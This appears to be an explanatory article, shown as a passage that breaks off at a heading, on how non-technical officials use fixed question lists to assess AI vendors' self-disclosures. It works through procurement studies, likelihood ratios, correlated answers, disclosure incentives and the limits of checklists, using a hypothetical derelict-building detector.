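# Short question protocols for officials scrutinizing AI systems: what the evidence shows

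## Question protocols and the officials who use them

A question protocol is a fixed list of questions that an official puts to whoever supplies or relies on an AI system. Some protocols include scoring rules or follow-up questions, but many are only the list. Judges, government buyers, auditors and insurance regulators use them, usually because they must make decisions about systems that they did not build and whose inner workings they cannot examine.

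A hypothetical city of 150,000 people wants software to identify derelict buildings from street photographs. Its procurement specialist has offers from two vendors. One promises "high accuracy", and the other claims 90 percent accuracy based on its own internal tests. Nobody on the city's staff could test either product on local photographs, and neither vendor will give access before the city signs a contract. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) found both kinds of claim in forms that vendors had filled in for US local governments.

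### Why officials depend on vendors

For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees in seven US cities, five of which could not develop AI themselves. Where a city had not yet set standards for AI, staff were often unsure "what questions to ask". They relied on sales demonstrations instead, and vendors did not volunteer basic facts. In one chatbot purchase, neither the city nor the vendor mentioned that the chatbot might give people wrong information.

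Asking vendors questions did not always help. Some vendors called basic facts about their systems proprietary. Others reported results on their own datasets, so cities could not compare the products' figures. Staff also struggled to interpret the figures they received. One privacy specialist, whose department asked vendors for a statistical measure of fit, wondered how anyone there would know whether the number was good.

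Officials elsewhere have similar trouble. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Buying AI* (2024), a review of 16 documents that guide or bind English councils, found more than 50 terms for benefits to society but little practical help on how to question a supplier. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a framework from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), auditors struggle to see how AI systems work because some software is inherently hard to understand and some vendors will not reveal how theirs works.

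What remains is self-disclosure, meaning information that a vendor supplies about its own system and that nobody else has checked. A question protocol is an attempt to get more out of it. Someone with expertise writes the questions once, and many non-technical officials (people who must decide about an AI system without training in machine learning or statistics) can then put them. Four examples show the range:

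- A judge in a US state court can use the bench cards in NCSC's *AI-generated evidence*, short guides from the National Center for State Courts with questions about where a piece of evidence came from and who has handled it.
- A city can send vendors the GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems*, a list of open questions that a group of US state and local governments wrote for use in purchasing.
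- An insurance examiner can work through NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement*, a draft set of questionnaires from the US state insurance commissioners, which the insurer answers even where it bought the system from someone else.
- A public auditor can follow the GAO framework, which pairs its questions with audit procedures and types of evidence to collect.

### The technical notions behind the questions

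Most of these systems are built with machine learning. The maker gives a program many examples, called training data, and the program adjusts itself until its outputs fit them. For the derelict-building software, the training data would be photographs that somebody had labelled "derelict" or "sound". The maker then checks whether the program has learned anything general by running it on test data, which are labelled photographs not used in training. If the two sets overlap, a high score may show only that the program can reproduce answers it was given in training.

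Accuracy is the share of test cases that the system gets right, and it can mislead. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 buildings in the city are derelict. Product A flags 40 of those 50, and also flags 60 sound buildings. The ten derelict buildings it misses are false negatives, the 60 sound buildings it flags are false positives, and its accuracy is 93 percent. Product B flags nothing, so it is right about all 950 sound buildings and its accuracy is 95 percent. A buyer who compares only accuracy will choose Product B, although it misses every derelict building.

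The two kinds of error also have different consequences. A false positive sends an inspector out for no reason, while a false negative leaves a dangerous building standing. The city must decide how many wasted trips it would accept to avoid missing one such building, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show this tradeoff.

The mix of cases in the test also affects the share of flags that are correct. Suppose the maker of Product A tested it on 500 derelict and 500 sound buildings. With the same error rates as before, about 93 percent of its flags would be correct. On the city's streets, where derelict buildings are rare, only 40 percent are. For this reason, *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) recommends that developers report results at the proportions found in real use, or separately for each class of case.

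Averages also hide differences in performance between subgroups. Suppose 25 of the 50 derelict buildings are in an old brick district and 25 are in newer suburbs. Product A might find 24 of the suburban buildings and 16 of the brick ones. Its overall detection rate would be 80 percent, but it would be 96 percent in the suburbs and 64 percent in the brick district. When the groups are people, divided by race, age or disability, a gap like this can determine whether a system is lawful. Staff interviewed by Johnson and colleagues had asked vendors for accuracy by demographic group, and some vendors had refused to provide it.

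The last notion, external validation, means testing a system on data from a place or time other than those it was built on, ideally with someone other than its maker doing the testing. Software built on photographs of a dry, sunny city may do poorly in snow, and testing it on more photographs of that city won't show this. Shen and colleagues advise developers to use several independent outside datasets, include enough hard cases, and disclose if they haven't done this kind of testing.

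In their paper, they also assessed how much of two procurement checklists, one from the World Economic Forum and one from the Canadian government, fully qualified experts could verify. Quite a lot was checkable, but they list as an open problem which statistics would show that data gathered in one city suit a system for another. So even an expert may be unable to tell from the paperwork whether a system will work in the buyer's city, and a trial on local photographs is more useful than any answer to that question.

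### Four jobs for one list

The simplest use of a protocol is to obtain information. Even a crude list of questions can do this, because vendors often say nothing until someone asks. In the chatbot purchase, one question about wrong answers would have raised the subject.

A list of questions can also start a conversation. Kuehnert and colleagues quote a vendor who was asked about conditions in which its product does poorly and replied that outcomes "totally depend on the use case". This answer contains almost no information, but the buyer can then describe the city's own use and ask again.

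Questions can help an official sort good AI systems from bad only if the makers of good and bad systems answer differently and the official notices the difference. If every vendor says it takes bias seriously, the answer doesn't help a buyer choose. Regulators sometimes have a more modest aim. The NAIC suggests that examiners use its first questionnaire, which covers how many systems an insurer runs and what they are for, to decide whether the insurer needs further questions.

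Finally, written answers help hold vendors accountable. They record what a vendor claimed and when, so a city, an auditor or a court can later compare the claims with what happened. This is easiest if the contract includes the answers. A question can serve this purpose even if it doesn't help the buyer choose between vendors. If every vendor writes that it has tested for bias, for example, any vendor that never ran such a test has made a false statement in writing.

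These jobs conflict. The GovAI Coalition keeps completed FactSheets in a public registry, which preserves a record and lets agencies look up products. But competitors can also read the answers, and vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues that they held back details of their methods for that reason. Conversation and sorting also conflict. One agency official recalled a vendor that gave an honest, imperfect answer because it knew the exercise "wasn't a 'gotcha'". If that answer had been scored in a competition, the vendor's candour could have lost it the sale. Kuehnert and colleagues attribute much of the form's weakness as an evaluation tool to interviewees wanting it to showcase products, support quality assessment and begin a long relationship all at once.

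### What would count as evidence that a protocol works

*GAO Publishes Groundbreaking Framework for AI Accountability*, an article in the public auditors' trade journal *INTOSAI Journal*, credits the framework with enabling "non-experts to ask the right questions about AI systems". That may well be true, but the article only describes the framework, and establishing the claim would require observing non-experts using it.

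How much evidence a protocol needs depends on its purpose. A list meant to open a conversation may need only evidence that the second round of answers is better than the first, but one meant to pick the better product needs much stronger evidence. The findings people offer in support of a protocol fall into roughly six grades, from weak to strong.

1. Officials use it. More than 300 public-sector organisations and hundreds of vendors have used the GovAI FactSheet, by the count that Kuehnert and colleagues give. This shows demand for some such list. It also reflects a rule, since a vendor that wants to join the coalition or sell to its members now has to submit the form.

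2. Vendors fill it in. Completeness is easy to count, and the coalition's own review of FactSheets concentrates on it. But a form can be complete and nearly empty. A questionnaire from the Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance has a yes/no question on whether the insurer keeps documentation for each AI system, covering its purpose, data sources, validation, bias checks and monitoring. One tick answers all of it.

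3. The answers are informative. Here somebody has to read them against a standard. When Kuehnert and colleagues did so for 39 completed FactSheets, 21 contained no performance results, and 18 of those 21 named a measure without giving a number for it. Claims of "high accuracy" came with no account of the data behind them. Even a good result on this test would show only that vendors had written enough for a reader to interpret. It would not show that what they wrote was true, and as Shen and colleagues put it, "a requirement that cannot be checked will not effectively provide protection".

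4. Different readers agree. If two buyers draw opposite conclusions from the same answers, the outcome depends on who happened to read them. Raw agreement flatters a protocol: two buyers who each wave through nine vendors in ten at random will agree 82 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so a study has to subtract what chance alone would produce. The data may already exist. One specialist showed Johnson and colleagues her city's purchasing software, where ten colleagues had each scored every vendor from 1 to 15 on several criteria before they met to compare. Those first scores are what a study of agreement needs. Of course, ten readers can also agree on the vendor with the best prose.

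5. The answers predict performance. A study of this kind records the answers first, then measures the systems independently and compares. Cities can do some of the measuring. One of those that Johnson and colleagues studied worked out its own metrics for a gunshot detector after the vendor offered none. The harder problem is that a city measures only what it buys. If the protocol kept out the worst products, nobody finds out how badly they would have done, and among the products that got through, good answers may look unrelated to good performance even though the screening worked.

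6. Decisions improve. The cleanest test would take products of known quality, show them to two groups of officials, give the protocol to one group at random, and count how often each group chose the better product. A protocol could pass the fifth test and still fail this one in practice, because an official may read the answers correctly and have no power to act on them. In one city that Johnson and colleagues describe, a vendor told an IT director that basic information about its model's performance was "proprietary". City policy required an AI review and ruled that answer unacceptable, so the director refused the purchase. Reviewers in other cities lacked that authority, and many purchases went ahead although the vendor had not met the city's standards. Free and low-cost tools often bypassed the purchasing department altogether: in some cities an employee could buy one on a government card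 without telling anyone, and then nobody put any questions to the vendor at all.

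## How much one answer can tell an official

An answer's likelihood ratio is the probability of getting that answer from the vendor of a good system, divided by the probability of getting it from the vendor of a bad one. A ratio of 1 means the answer is equally likely from either, so the official learns nothing about whether the system is good. Doctors use the same measure for medical tests. *Advancing diagnostic certainty in Alzheimer's disease*, a review of how doctors diagnose the disease, gives a ratio above 10 as the sign of a good test.

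To use the ratio, an official needs a starting estimate of how likely a product is to be good, expressed as odds (the chance that it is good divided by the chance that it is bad). Bayes' rule then says:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

"Prior" means before hearing the answer and "posterior" means after.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose vendors claim that 100 products can identify derelict buildings, and 30 of them would work well enough in the city to be worth buying. The prior odds that a product is good are 30 to 70, or 0.43. The city asks each vendor, "Do you test for bias?" Vendors of good products say yes 95 percent of the time, and vendors of bad ones say yes 90 percent of the time. A yes therefore multiplies the odds by 95/90, or about 1.06, which raises them to 0.45. The chance that the product is good rises from 30 to 31 percent.

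Suppose the city instead requests results from a test run by someone other than the vendor, and that 60 percent of good vendors and 15 percent of bad ones can send them. The ratio is 4, so if the vendor sends the results, the odds that the product is good rise to 1.71, or a 63 percent chance.

| Answer | Good vendors | Bad vendors | Ratio | Chance the product is good (30% before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
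| "Yes, we test for bias" | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 31% |
| "No, we don't" | 5% | 10% | 0.5 | 18% |
| Sends external test results | 60% | 15% | 4 | 63% |
| Doesn't send them | 40% | 85% | 0.47 | 17% |

A "no" to the bias question counts against a vendor about as much as a failure to send test results. But the question is nearly useless because vendors rarely give that answer. Only eight or nine in 100 would say no, while about 71 would fail to send results.

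The result depends heavily on the starting estimate. An answer with a ratio of 4 raises a product's chance of being good from 10 percent to 31 percent, or from 60 percent to 86 percent. According to the Alzheimer's review, ratios also vary with the setting and with earlier tests. A question that separates small vendors well may not separate large ones, and ratios can shrink once vendors know the questions.

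### Ten weak questions

An official might hope to make up for weak questions by asking a lot of them. In principle this works. If the answers are independent, their ratios multiply, so ten answers with a ratio of 1.5 each have a combined ratio of about 58. That would take the city's product from 30 percent to 96 percent. (The bias question is too weak even for this. It would take 26 independent answers like it to match one set of external test results.)

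Two questions are independent here if, among vendors of bad products, those that say yes to the first are no more likely than the others to say yes to the second, and the same is true among vendors of good products. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* shows that a doctor who repeats a weak test often enough will eventually get an accurate diagnosis, but only if the repeated tests are independent in this sense.

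Vendors' answers probably won't be independent. The same employee may answer "Do you test for bias?", "Do you have a bias policy?" and "Does anyone review complaints about bias?" from the same policy document, and a bad vendor willing to say yes to the first question will likely say yes to the others. Ten answers that always go together give no more evidence than one, so their combined likelihood ratio is still 1.5, and the product's chance of being good is 39 percent.

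Most cases fall somewhere in between. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how many independent sources a set of correlated ones is worth. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, give the formula for J sources when every pair has the same correlation ρ:

equivalent number of independent sources = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

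Ten sources with a correlation of 0.5 give as much information as 1.8 independent ones. Adding more barely helps, because the equivalent number of independent sources cannot exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which here is 2. The formula is for numerical estimates, so it is only a rough guide to yes/no answers. For the ten questions above, it gives a combined ratio of about 2 instead of 58, and a 47 percent chance that the product is good.

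Correlations this high are common among human experts. Broomell and Budescu describe 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine who forecast its yearly page sales from the same five facts. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60, so by the formula the 13 together were equivalent to about 1.6 independent forecasters.

AI models that grade other models' work have the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI judges did not meaningfully outperform its best member on any dataset. *RoPoLL* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.49 on two of its three datasets. At that level, a panel of any size is worth at most about two independent judges. Variety helps somewhat. In *SynthAVE* (2026), pairs of judges from different model families had a lower correlation (0.34) than pairs from the same family (0.53), though all 21 judges together were worth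 about 2.6 independent ones.

Test scores can also overlap in what they measure. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 90 percent of the variation in language models' scores on five standard tests. A vendor that submits five high scores on such tests has mostly shown that the underlying model is generally capable. The city shouldn't count them as five separate reasons to think that the product can recognise a derelict brick house.

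An official will rarely know how strongly answers are correlated. *Honey authenticity*, a paper on reporting forensic tests of honey, suggests a conservative approach of counting only one of two findings that may be strongly correlated. For a questionnaire, that could mean grouping all the questions that one policy document would answer and counting the group once. The next question should then be about something else, such as a customer the city can telephone.

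### Why a total score can mislead

Likelihood ratios are combined by multiplying them, so a scoresheet that adds points can give too little weight to one damaging answer. Suppose a protocol has ten questions worth one point each and a pass mark of eight. A vendor could give fine answers to nine, reveal in the tenth that its product misses most derelict buildings, and still pass with nine points.

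*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) includes a clear case of a disqualifying answer. In its experiment, 330 people chose among simulated AI systems, some good and some bad. In some versions, each system carried an accuracy label. All the good systems had a high label, and so did a third of the bad ones. A high label was therefore three times as likely on a good system as on a bad one, a ratio of 3. Only bad systems had a low label, so its ratio was zero. Because the ratios for separate answers are multiplied together, no number of good answers elsewhere could make up for a low label, whereas a ten-point scoresheet would have deducted only one point for it.

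Points can work if they are logarithms of the ratios, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the ratios. External test results would then earn about 26 times as many points as a yes to the bias question. Correlated questions would still be counted twice. A disqualifying answer has a ratio of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so it needs a separate rule outside the score. The city policy that let an IT director refuse a purchase because the vendor called basic performance information "proprietary" was a rule of this kind.

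### What makes vendors answer differently

"Yes, we test for bias" is an attestation, an answer that only asserts something. Economists call such statements cheap talk. They take no money or effort to make, so bad vendors make them as readily as good ones unless a false answer could bring a penalty later. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) argues that AI firms can gain more users through cues that make a product seem trustworthy than through information that users could verify.

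A vendor's statement that an outside expert has reviewed its system can look like evidence. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses how developers could publish the results of outside reviews, points out that the public can't learn what the reviewers found from such a statement alone.

An evidence request is a question that a vendor can answer only by producing something checkable, such as a test report, a log or a named customer. This is harder for bad vendors, who must either forge the evidence or reveal a poor result. But the evidence is useful only if someone can check it, which can be difficult for AI even when a test report is genuine. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine AI providers and found that outsiders generally could not verify that the model a provider tested was the one it served to customers. A city can ask which version was tested and require that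 version in the contract, though it may still have to take the vendor's word for which version it receives.

A buyer can also ask for something that is harder for a bad vendor to provide than for a good one. In Michael Spence's 1973 account, the classic example in economics, talented workers get more education to show employers that they are talented. This works if education is harder for everyone else. A 200-page questionnaire takes good and bad vendors about the same effort, so it does little to distinguish them, and its main effect may be to drive away small companies.

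A refund is better. Suppose the vendor must return $100,000 if its product fails a trial on local photographs, which good products do 5 percent of the time and bad ones 60 percent. Agreeing costs a good vendor $5,000 on average and a bad vendor $60,000. Some bad vendors will still sign, out of optimism or desperation, but the city then has a good chance of getting its money back.

### Whether to treat silence as bad news

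Vendors often decline to answer. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that buyers should assume the worst when a seller stays silent, and that sellers will therefore disclose everything.

In a hypothetical market, five vendors sell products that find 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50 percent of derelict buildings. Each knows its own figure and can prove it for free. If all five stay silent, the city can only assume the average, 70 percent, so the vendor at 90 percent does better by disclosing. The average of the other four is then 65 percent, so the vendor at 80 percent discloses too, and the vendors at 70 and 60 percent follow for the same reason. Only the worst vendor has nothing to gain by disclosing, so the city can infer its figure from its silence.

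Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a general version of this for a salesman who may conceal facts about a product but cannot misstate them. The proof assumes that disclosure is free and that the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back. A question protocol can help make the second assumption hold, because an empty box on a form reveals a missing figure that would go unnoticed in a sales presentation. By this reasoning, the 18 FactSheets in which vendors named a performance measure without giving a number should have worried their readers.

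Milgrom also considers a buyer who can absorb only a few of the available facts, in which case the salesman reports the most favourable ones. A vendor asked to "describe your product's performance" can do the same, but the official can prevent this by choosing in advance which figure the vendor must report. Even then, a vendor might run several tests and report only the best result. Suppose a product finds 70 percent of derelict buildings in the long run, and its maker tests it on ten different sets of 50 derelict buildings. Through luck alone, the best of the ten results will be about 80 percent on average. The official should therefore ask for the results of every test the vendor has run, although a vendor could still hide some.

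The argument for assuming the worst can fail in several ways:

- **Disclosure is costly.** Suppose proving a figure costs each of the five vendors as much as it would gain from 12 extra percentage points. If the bottom three stay silent, the city assumes their average, 60 percent. The vendor at 70 percent would gain only ten points by disclosing, so it says nothing, and silence now covers a fairly decent product as well as the worst one. An outside test can cost a small company a lot, and some vendors fear that competitors will read their answers.

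- **The vendor may not know.** Vendors with bad results can then hide among vendors with no results. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (2023) traces this exception to papers by Dye in 1985 and by Jung and Kwon in 1988. It is a good excuse for not knowing how a product will perform on a particular city's streets. It is a poor excuse for never having measured how many buildings the product misses anywhere.

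- **The reader draws no inference.** Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a simple game in which one player could disclose or withhold information from another. Players disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest, and many of those on the receiving end weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. An official who buys this kind of software once every few years gets hardly any feedback. A protocol could help by stating beside each question how the official should treat a blank.

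There is also evidence that sellers with the best products sometimes stay silent. Bond and Zeng (2018), in *Silence is Safest*, cite a study in which the restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings did not disclose them, while restaurants rated somewhat lower disclosed theirs to stand out from those below. Bond and Zeng themselves argue that a seller may stay silent because it doesn't know what its audience wants. A vendor unsure whether a city cares more about missed buildings or wasted inspections may give neither figure. The city can fix this by saying which matters more.

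A blank answer is a bad sign when any competent vendor could easily have answered the question. It is weaker evidence when the question asks for an expensive outside test, and the official should then ask why it was left blank before rejecting the product.

### Where to set the pass mark

An official can make the mistake of accepting a bad system or rejecting a good one. How sure the official needs to be depends on how much the city would lose from each mistake. If accepting a bad system would do harm C and rejecting a good one would forgo benefit B, the city should buy when the chance that the system is good exceeds C / (C + B).

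If both mistakes cost $100,000, the pass mark is 50 percent. A product with external test results has a 63 percent chance of being good, so the city should buy it. But if a bad product would cost $300,000, perhaps because the city would stop sending inspectors to buildings that the software had missed, the pass mark rises to 75 percent and 63 percent is no longer enough. To get from 30 percent to 75 percent, the city would need answers with a combined ratio of 7. The test results have a ratio of 4, so the city would need another, independent answer with a ratio of at least 1.75.

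A city that demands more proof also turns away more good products. In the example, 12 of the 30 good vendors could not send external test results. If a bad product would cost only $30,000, the pass mark would be 23 percent, and the city should buy even before asking anything. A question would then be worth asking only if some answer could change that decision. A vendor's failure to send test results would change it, because it lowers the chance that the product is good to 17 percent.

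Erlei and colleagues compared people's choices with a rule of this kind. Participants made 30 judgments, such as whether a hotel review was genuine, and earned 30 coins for each correct one. They could make each judgment themselves, with an expected accuracy of about 55 percent, or hand it to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90 percent of the time and bad ones 15 percent. Handing over a judgment therefore made sense if the chosen system had at least a 53 percent chance of being good. When six of the ten systems were bad, a randomly chosen system had only a 40 percent chance of being good, but one with a high accuracy label had a 67 percent chance.

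The labels helped people choose better systems. When six of the ten systems were bad, participants who saw labels earned about 24 more coins per ten decisions than those who saw none. But the labels did not change how often people used AI. When nine of the ten systems were bad, even a system with a high label had only a 25 percent chance of being good, and participants handed too many decisions to AI. Another group faced the same nine bad systems but had enough information to identify the good one with certainty. They used AI for only 58 percent of their decisions, which cost them an average of 147 coins over the experiment.

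## What vendors disclose when a city sends them questions

The GovAI Coalition exists because vendors did not answer questions. *Government AI Coalition*, the coalition's page on its history, says that staff in San José asked companies about privacy and data use in 2023 and found them hesitant to reply. Other agencies had the same complaint, and about 50 of them came to a first meeting that November. *San Jose moves GovAI coalition into non-profit model* (Andrews, 2026) reports that the coalition had members in more than 900 agencies by April 2026. Vendors may be less willing to ignore a form used by hundreds of possible customers than questions from one small city.

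Kuehnert and colleagues studied what vendors write on that form. They read 39 FactSheets submitted by October 2025 and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

### The form and a model answer

The researchers counted 23 open-ended prompts in the FactSheet, each with a blank answer box. They cover what the system is for, how the vendor trained and tested it, which biases it has, when it performs poorly, and how users can report problems. Many contain several questions. The one on training data covers how the vendor trained the system, what data it used, how often it adds more, and whether it obtained all of it legally. The one on performance covers which measures the vendor uses, how the system currently scores on them, and how a user can monitor performance after installation.

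Only one prompt on the GovAI Coalition's form comes close to a request for evidence. With it, an agency asks whether the vendor or an independent party has studied the system's accuracy, bias or unequal effects on different groups, and whether the agency can see the study, including its "methodology and results."

Vendors can see what a full answer looks like in Sacramento County's *AI Fact Sheet for Third Party Systems*, a local copy of the form that comes with a sample for a fictitious company whose software recognises sounds. In the sample, the company identifies its training and testing data, a public collection of audio clips from Google, and gives numerical results. It also discloses that most of the clips are of voices and music, that nobody has evaluated the bias this might cause, and that the software makes mistakes when a recording is noisy or has more than two kinds of sound.

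The sample is weakest on the prompt about independent studies, where the fictitious company writes only that results "can be provided upon request". A real vendor could follow the county's example by copying this answer and still provide no evidence.

### What the 39 vendors wrote

Two of the researchers scored the answers with a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an advocacy group. A score of 1 means little or no relevant information, 2 means partial disclosure and 3 means substantive disclosure. They scored each FactSheet on intended use, governance (how the company oversees its AI), training data, and evaluation. For each subject they read all the relevant boxes together, so information counted whichever of those boxes the vendor put it in. They scored the FactSheets separately and then settled their differences by discussion. They report high initial agreement but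 give no figure.

Vendors did best on intended use, where 16 of the 39 scored 3. Many explained clearly that their product was for, say, processing permits or spotting urban blight. The results for training data and evaluation were much worse:

| Score | Training data: example | FactSheets | Evaluation: example | FactSheets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data "collected with proprietary methods" | 22 | "High accuracy" in internal tests | 21 |
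| 2 | Web pages that government customers had published | 10 | 79.5% precision, with a target of 90% | 18 |
| 3 | A random sample of text from free accounts, with identifying details removed | 7 | None | 0 |

(The 7 and the 18 come from subtraction. The paper's summary gives 22 rather than 21 for the lowest evaluation score, and its appendix has no count that would settle the matter. The detailed passage on evaluation gives 21 and breaks that number down further, so 21 is probably right, and 22 may be the training data figure carried over.)

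About half of the vendors gave no performance results, and none described its testing in enough detail to earn full marks. The vendor that reported 79.5 percent precision did not explain how it had tested its chatbot. None of the reported evaluations used a public dataset. Each vendor chooses its own measure and test for the FactSheet, which the GovAI Coalition describes as an AI system's "nutrition facts". Food manufacturers, by contrast, have to report the same quantities in the same units.

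The wording of the form may be partly why some vendors gave no results. Most of these vendors had named a measure, such as word error rate, the proportion of words that transcription software gets wrong. They answered the first question in the performance box but not the second. A separate box for the number would make the omission easier to notice. "Performance" is also ambiguous. One vendor reported a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time", which is useful to a buyer but doesn't measure whether the reports are correct.

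Some of the gap between subjects could come from the rubric. To score 3 on evaluation, a vendor has to describe its methods and results, who did the testing, and when it will test again. To score 3 on intended use, it has to list specific tasks and some inappropriate or untested uses, according to TechBetter's *New research*, a summary by Ravit Dotan, who co-wrote the study. A vendor can write that list quickly without running any tests. But the rubric can't explain why so many vendors got the lowest score on evaluation, since a single test result would have earned a higher one.

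*Opening the Book* (Quay-de la Vallee and Thakur, 2025), a review of school technology, found a similar pattern without using the FactSheet. It scored more than 100 companies on what they had published about their AI products, in eight categories worth two points each. The average score was 4 out of 16. Companies that disclosed something tended to concentrate on intended use and on making the information easy to find. For 65 percent of companies, zero was the most common category score, according to Route Fifty's *New tool aims to help schools vet AI tech in education* (2025). CDT wrote both rubrics, so the two reviews aren't fully independent. Still, vendors seem to favour the same subjects whether or not anyone has sent them a form, which suggests that rewording the FactSheet would solve only part of the problem.

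### Vendors that won't answer and vendors that can't

Vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues that they worried competitors could get their answers through public-records laws, which let people request documents that a government holds. "Everything's FOIAed", one said, referring to the Freedom of Information Act. Small companies were especially worried because they have few lawyers to advise them on what is safe to write.

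Vendors most wanted to protect the instructions they give their models, the rules of thumb built into their products, and their methods of fine-tuning (training an existing model further for a particular job). Fear of competitors is a good reason to leave these out, but a much weaker reason to leave out results. If the maker of the derelict-building software writes that its product found 80 of 100 derelict buildings in a trial, a competitor learns almost nothing about how to copy it. The competitor might learn that its own product is better and use that to win the sale, but the city is trying to make that same comparison.

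Other vendors couldn't answer. Many build their products on a model they pay a larger developer to use, such as GPT-4, and often can't find out what data the developer used or on what terms it obtained the data. Several interviewees wanted the form changed to reflect this, for example by adding a standard list of common models. The developers' own publications may not help much. *From Claim to Check* examined 61 claims that 12 model makers had published about their models, and found that outsiders could directly verify only 21 percent using the information released with the claims.

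However, a vendor can test its own product without knowing how another company trained the underlying model. A company that sells a chatbot for permit applicants could write 200 typical questions, check the chatbot's answers against the city's rules and report how many were wrong. Dependence on other companies' models may explain many of the low scores for training data, but it explains few of those for evaluation. Nobody has counted how many gaps had each cause, and Kuehnert and colleagues caution that they can't infer a vendor's intentions from what it wrote.

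An official who gets a thin answer can start by considering whether the vendor could have found out:

| Missing information | Could the vendor find out? | What the official could do |
|---|---|---|
| What data another company used to train the underlying model | Often not | Ask which model it is and what its developer has published |
| How the vendor adapted the model | Yes, but it may be a trade secret | Ask for results instead of methods |
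| How often the product makes mistakes | Yes, by testing it | Ask for a trial on the city's data before signing |
| Whether the vendor will train its models on the city's data | Yes | Count a refusal against the vendor |

The last row comes from interviews by Johnson and colleagues, in which employees reported that vendors had refused to disclose their plans for customers' data. Lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain these refusals, because the plans are the vendors' own.

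Vendors also had little to gain from a careful answer. Several saw the FactSheet mainly as advertising, and one wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. A city can give vendors a reason to answer carefully only if it is willing to buy something else, and often it can't. Johnson and colleagues heard of companies that added AI features to software a city already relied on, so the city had no new purchase to refuse. One city stopped paying for Zoom because its staff were uncomfortable with the AI notetaker, but employees elsewhere struggled even to switch such features off.

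### What officials can do with a good answer

Even a properly completed form can be hard to interpret. The fictitious company in the Sacramento sample reports a "mean average precision" of 0.357 and an "area under the curve" of 0.968. An official could wrongly conclude from the first number alone that the software fails two times out of three, or from the second alone that it is nearly perfect. The area under the curve is the chance that the software gives a higher score to a clip that contains a certain sound than to one that doesn't. For a rare sound, this can be close to 1 even if most of the clips the software picks out don't contain it, but mean average precision drops when that happens. To judge either number, the official would need to see what other products score on the same clips.

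The city employees whom Johnson and colleagues interviewed had this problem with real vendors. The privacy specialist who couldn't tell whether a vendor's figure was good wanted someone with technical knowledge to set acceptable levels of accuracy and error. People who write guidance on buying AI have deliberately left that to each city, because cities differ in how much risk they will accept. That is reasonable, but it means that cities get questions from experts and must then decide alone what levels are acceptable, which is the hardest part.

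When cities review software, they usually check whether a product is secure, easy to use and compatible with their other systems. Reviewers don't normally ask whether it works, because they assume that ordinary software does what its programmers intended. Some agencies rely on certificates such as SOC 2, which covers how a company protects data, but no comparable certificate exists for a model's accuracy or bias. Most local governments are probably worse off than these interviews suggest, because the seven cities were larger than average and employees in the smaller ones were less likely to know where to find help.

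Zick, Kortz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Procurement Checklists*, doubt that a better list would fix this. After examining the Canadian and World Economic Forum checklists and speaking to officials who had seen them used in Canada, Brazil and Singapore, they concluded that a checklist reminds an expert what to check but does not replace the expert. They worry that an official without expertise will accept any plausible answer. They also had a university lab look for ways to satisfy the wording of one list while defeating its purpose, and the lab found several.

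Their best example is a system that predicts which defendants will commit another crime. It is equally accurate for Black and white defendants, but its mistakes about Black defendants label them high risk and its mistakes about white defendants label them low risk. Here is a less extreme version with invented numbers. The system assesses 1,000 people in each group, of whom 300 go on to reoffend:

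| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly labelled high risk | 150 of 700 (21%) | 50 of 700 (7%) |
| Wrongly labelled low risk | 50 of 300 (17%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |
| Overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |

Among defendants who would not reoffend, Black defendants are three times as likely as white defendants to get a high-risk label. A vendor could still truthfully report 80 percent accuracy for both races, and a judge or buyer might well conclude that the system treats them alike.

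A list of questions can avoid this trap. An expert could replace "Is the system equally accurate for all groups?" with "In each group, how many people did it wrongly label high risk, and how many did it wrongly label low risk?" Officials can compare error rates such as 21 percent and 7 percent without training in statistics.

In another of their examples, a health system uses an algorithm to decide who needs extra care by predicting how much care each person will use. The algorithm may predict this accurately for every group and still be unfair, because people who have trouble getting to a doctor use less care than they need. The algorithm will then give them too little care, and their low use in future will make its predictions look correct. The improved question about errors would not reveal this. The official would have to ask what the system predicts, and then notice that using care and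 needing care are different. Experts can add questions as they learn of new failures, but a non-expert with the list will still miss any failure the questions don't cover.

Zick and colleagues make a strong argument, but they did not test how well non-experts do with checklists, so they can't say how much of an expert's work a good list could replace. They wrote in April 2024 that they didn't expect the need for human experts to change in the foreseeable future. AI models have improved greatly since then, and an official could now ask one to look for problems in a vendor's answers. None of the studies discussed here tested whether that helps.

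They do think that a list can show non-experts what they don't know, so that they ask for help. This works only if there is someone to ask. Some of the governments they spoke to had specialist units, but officials said it was hard to get agencies to consult these units. The units had time for outreach only because governments were buying just a few AI systems a year.

### The case for asking anyway

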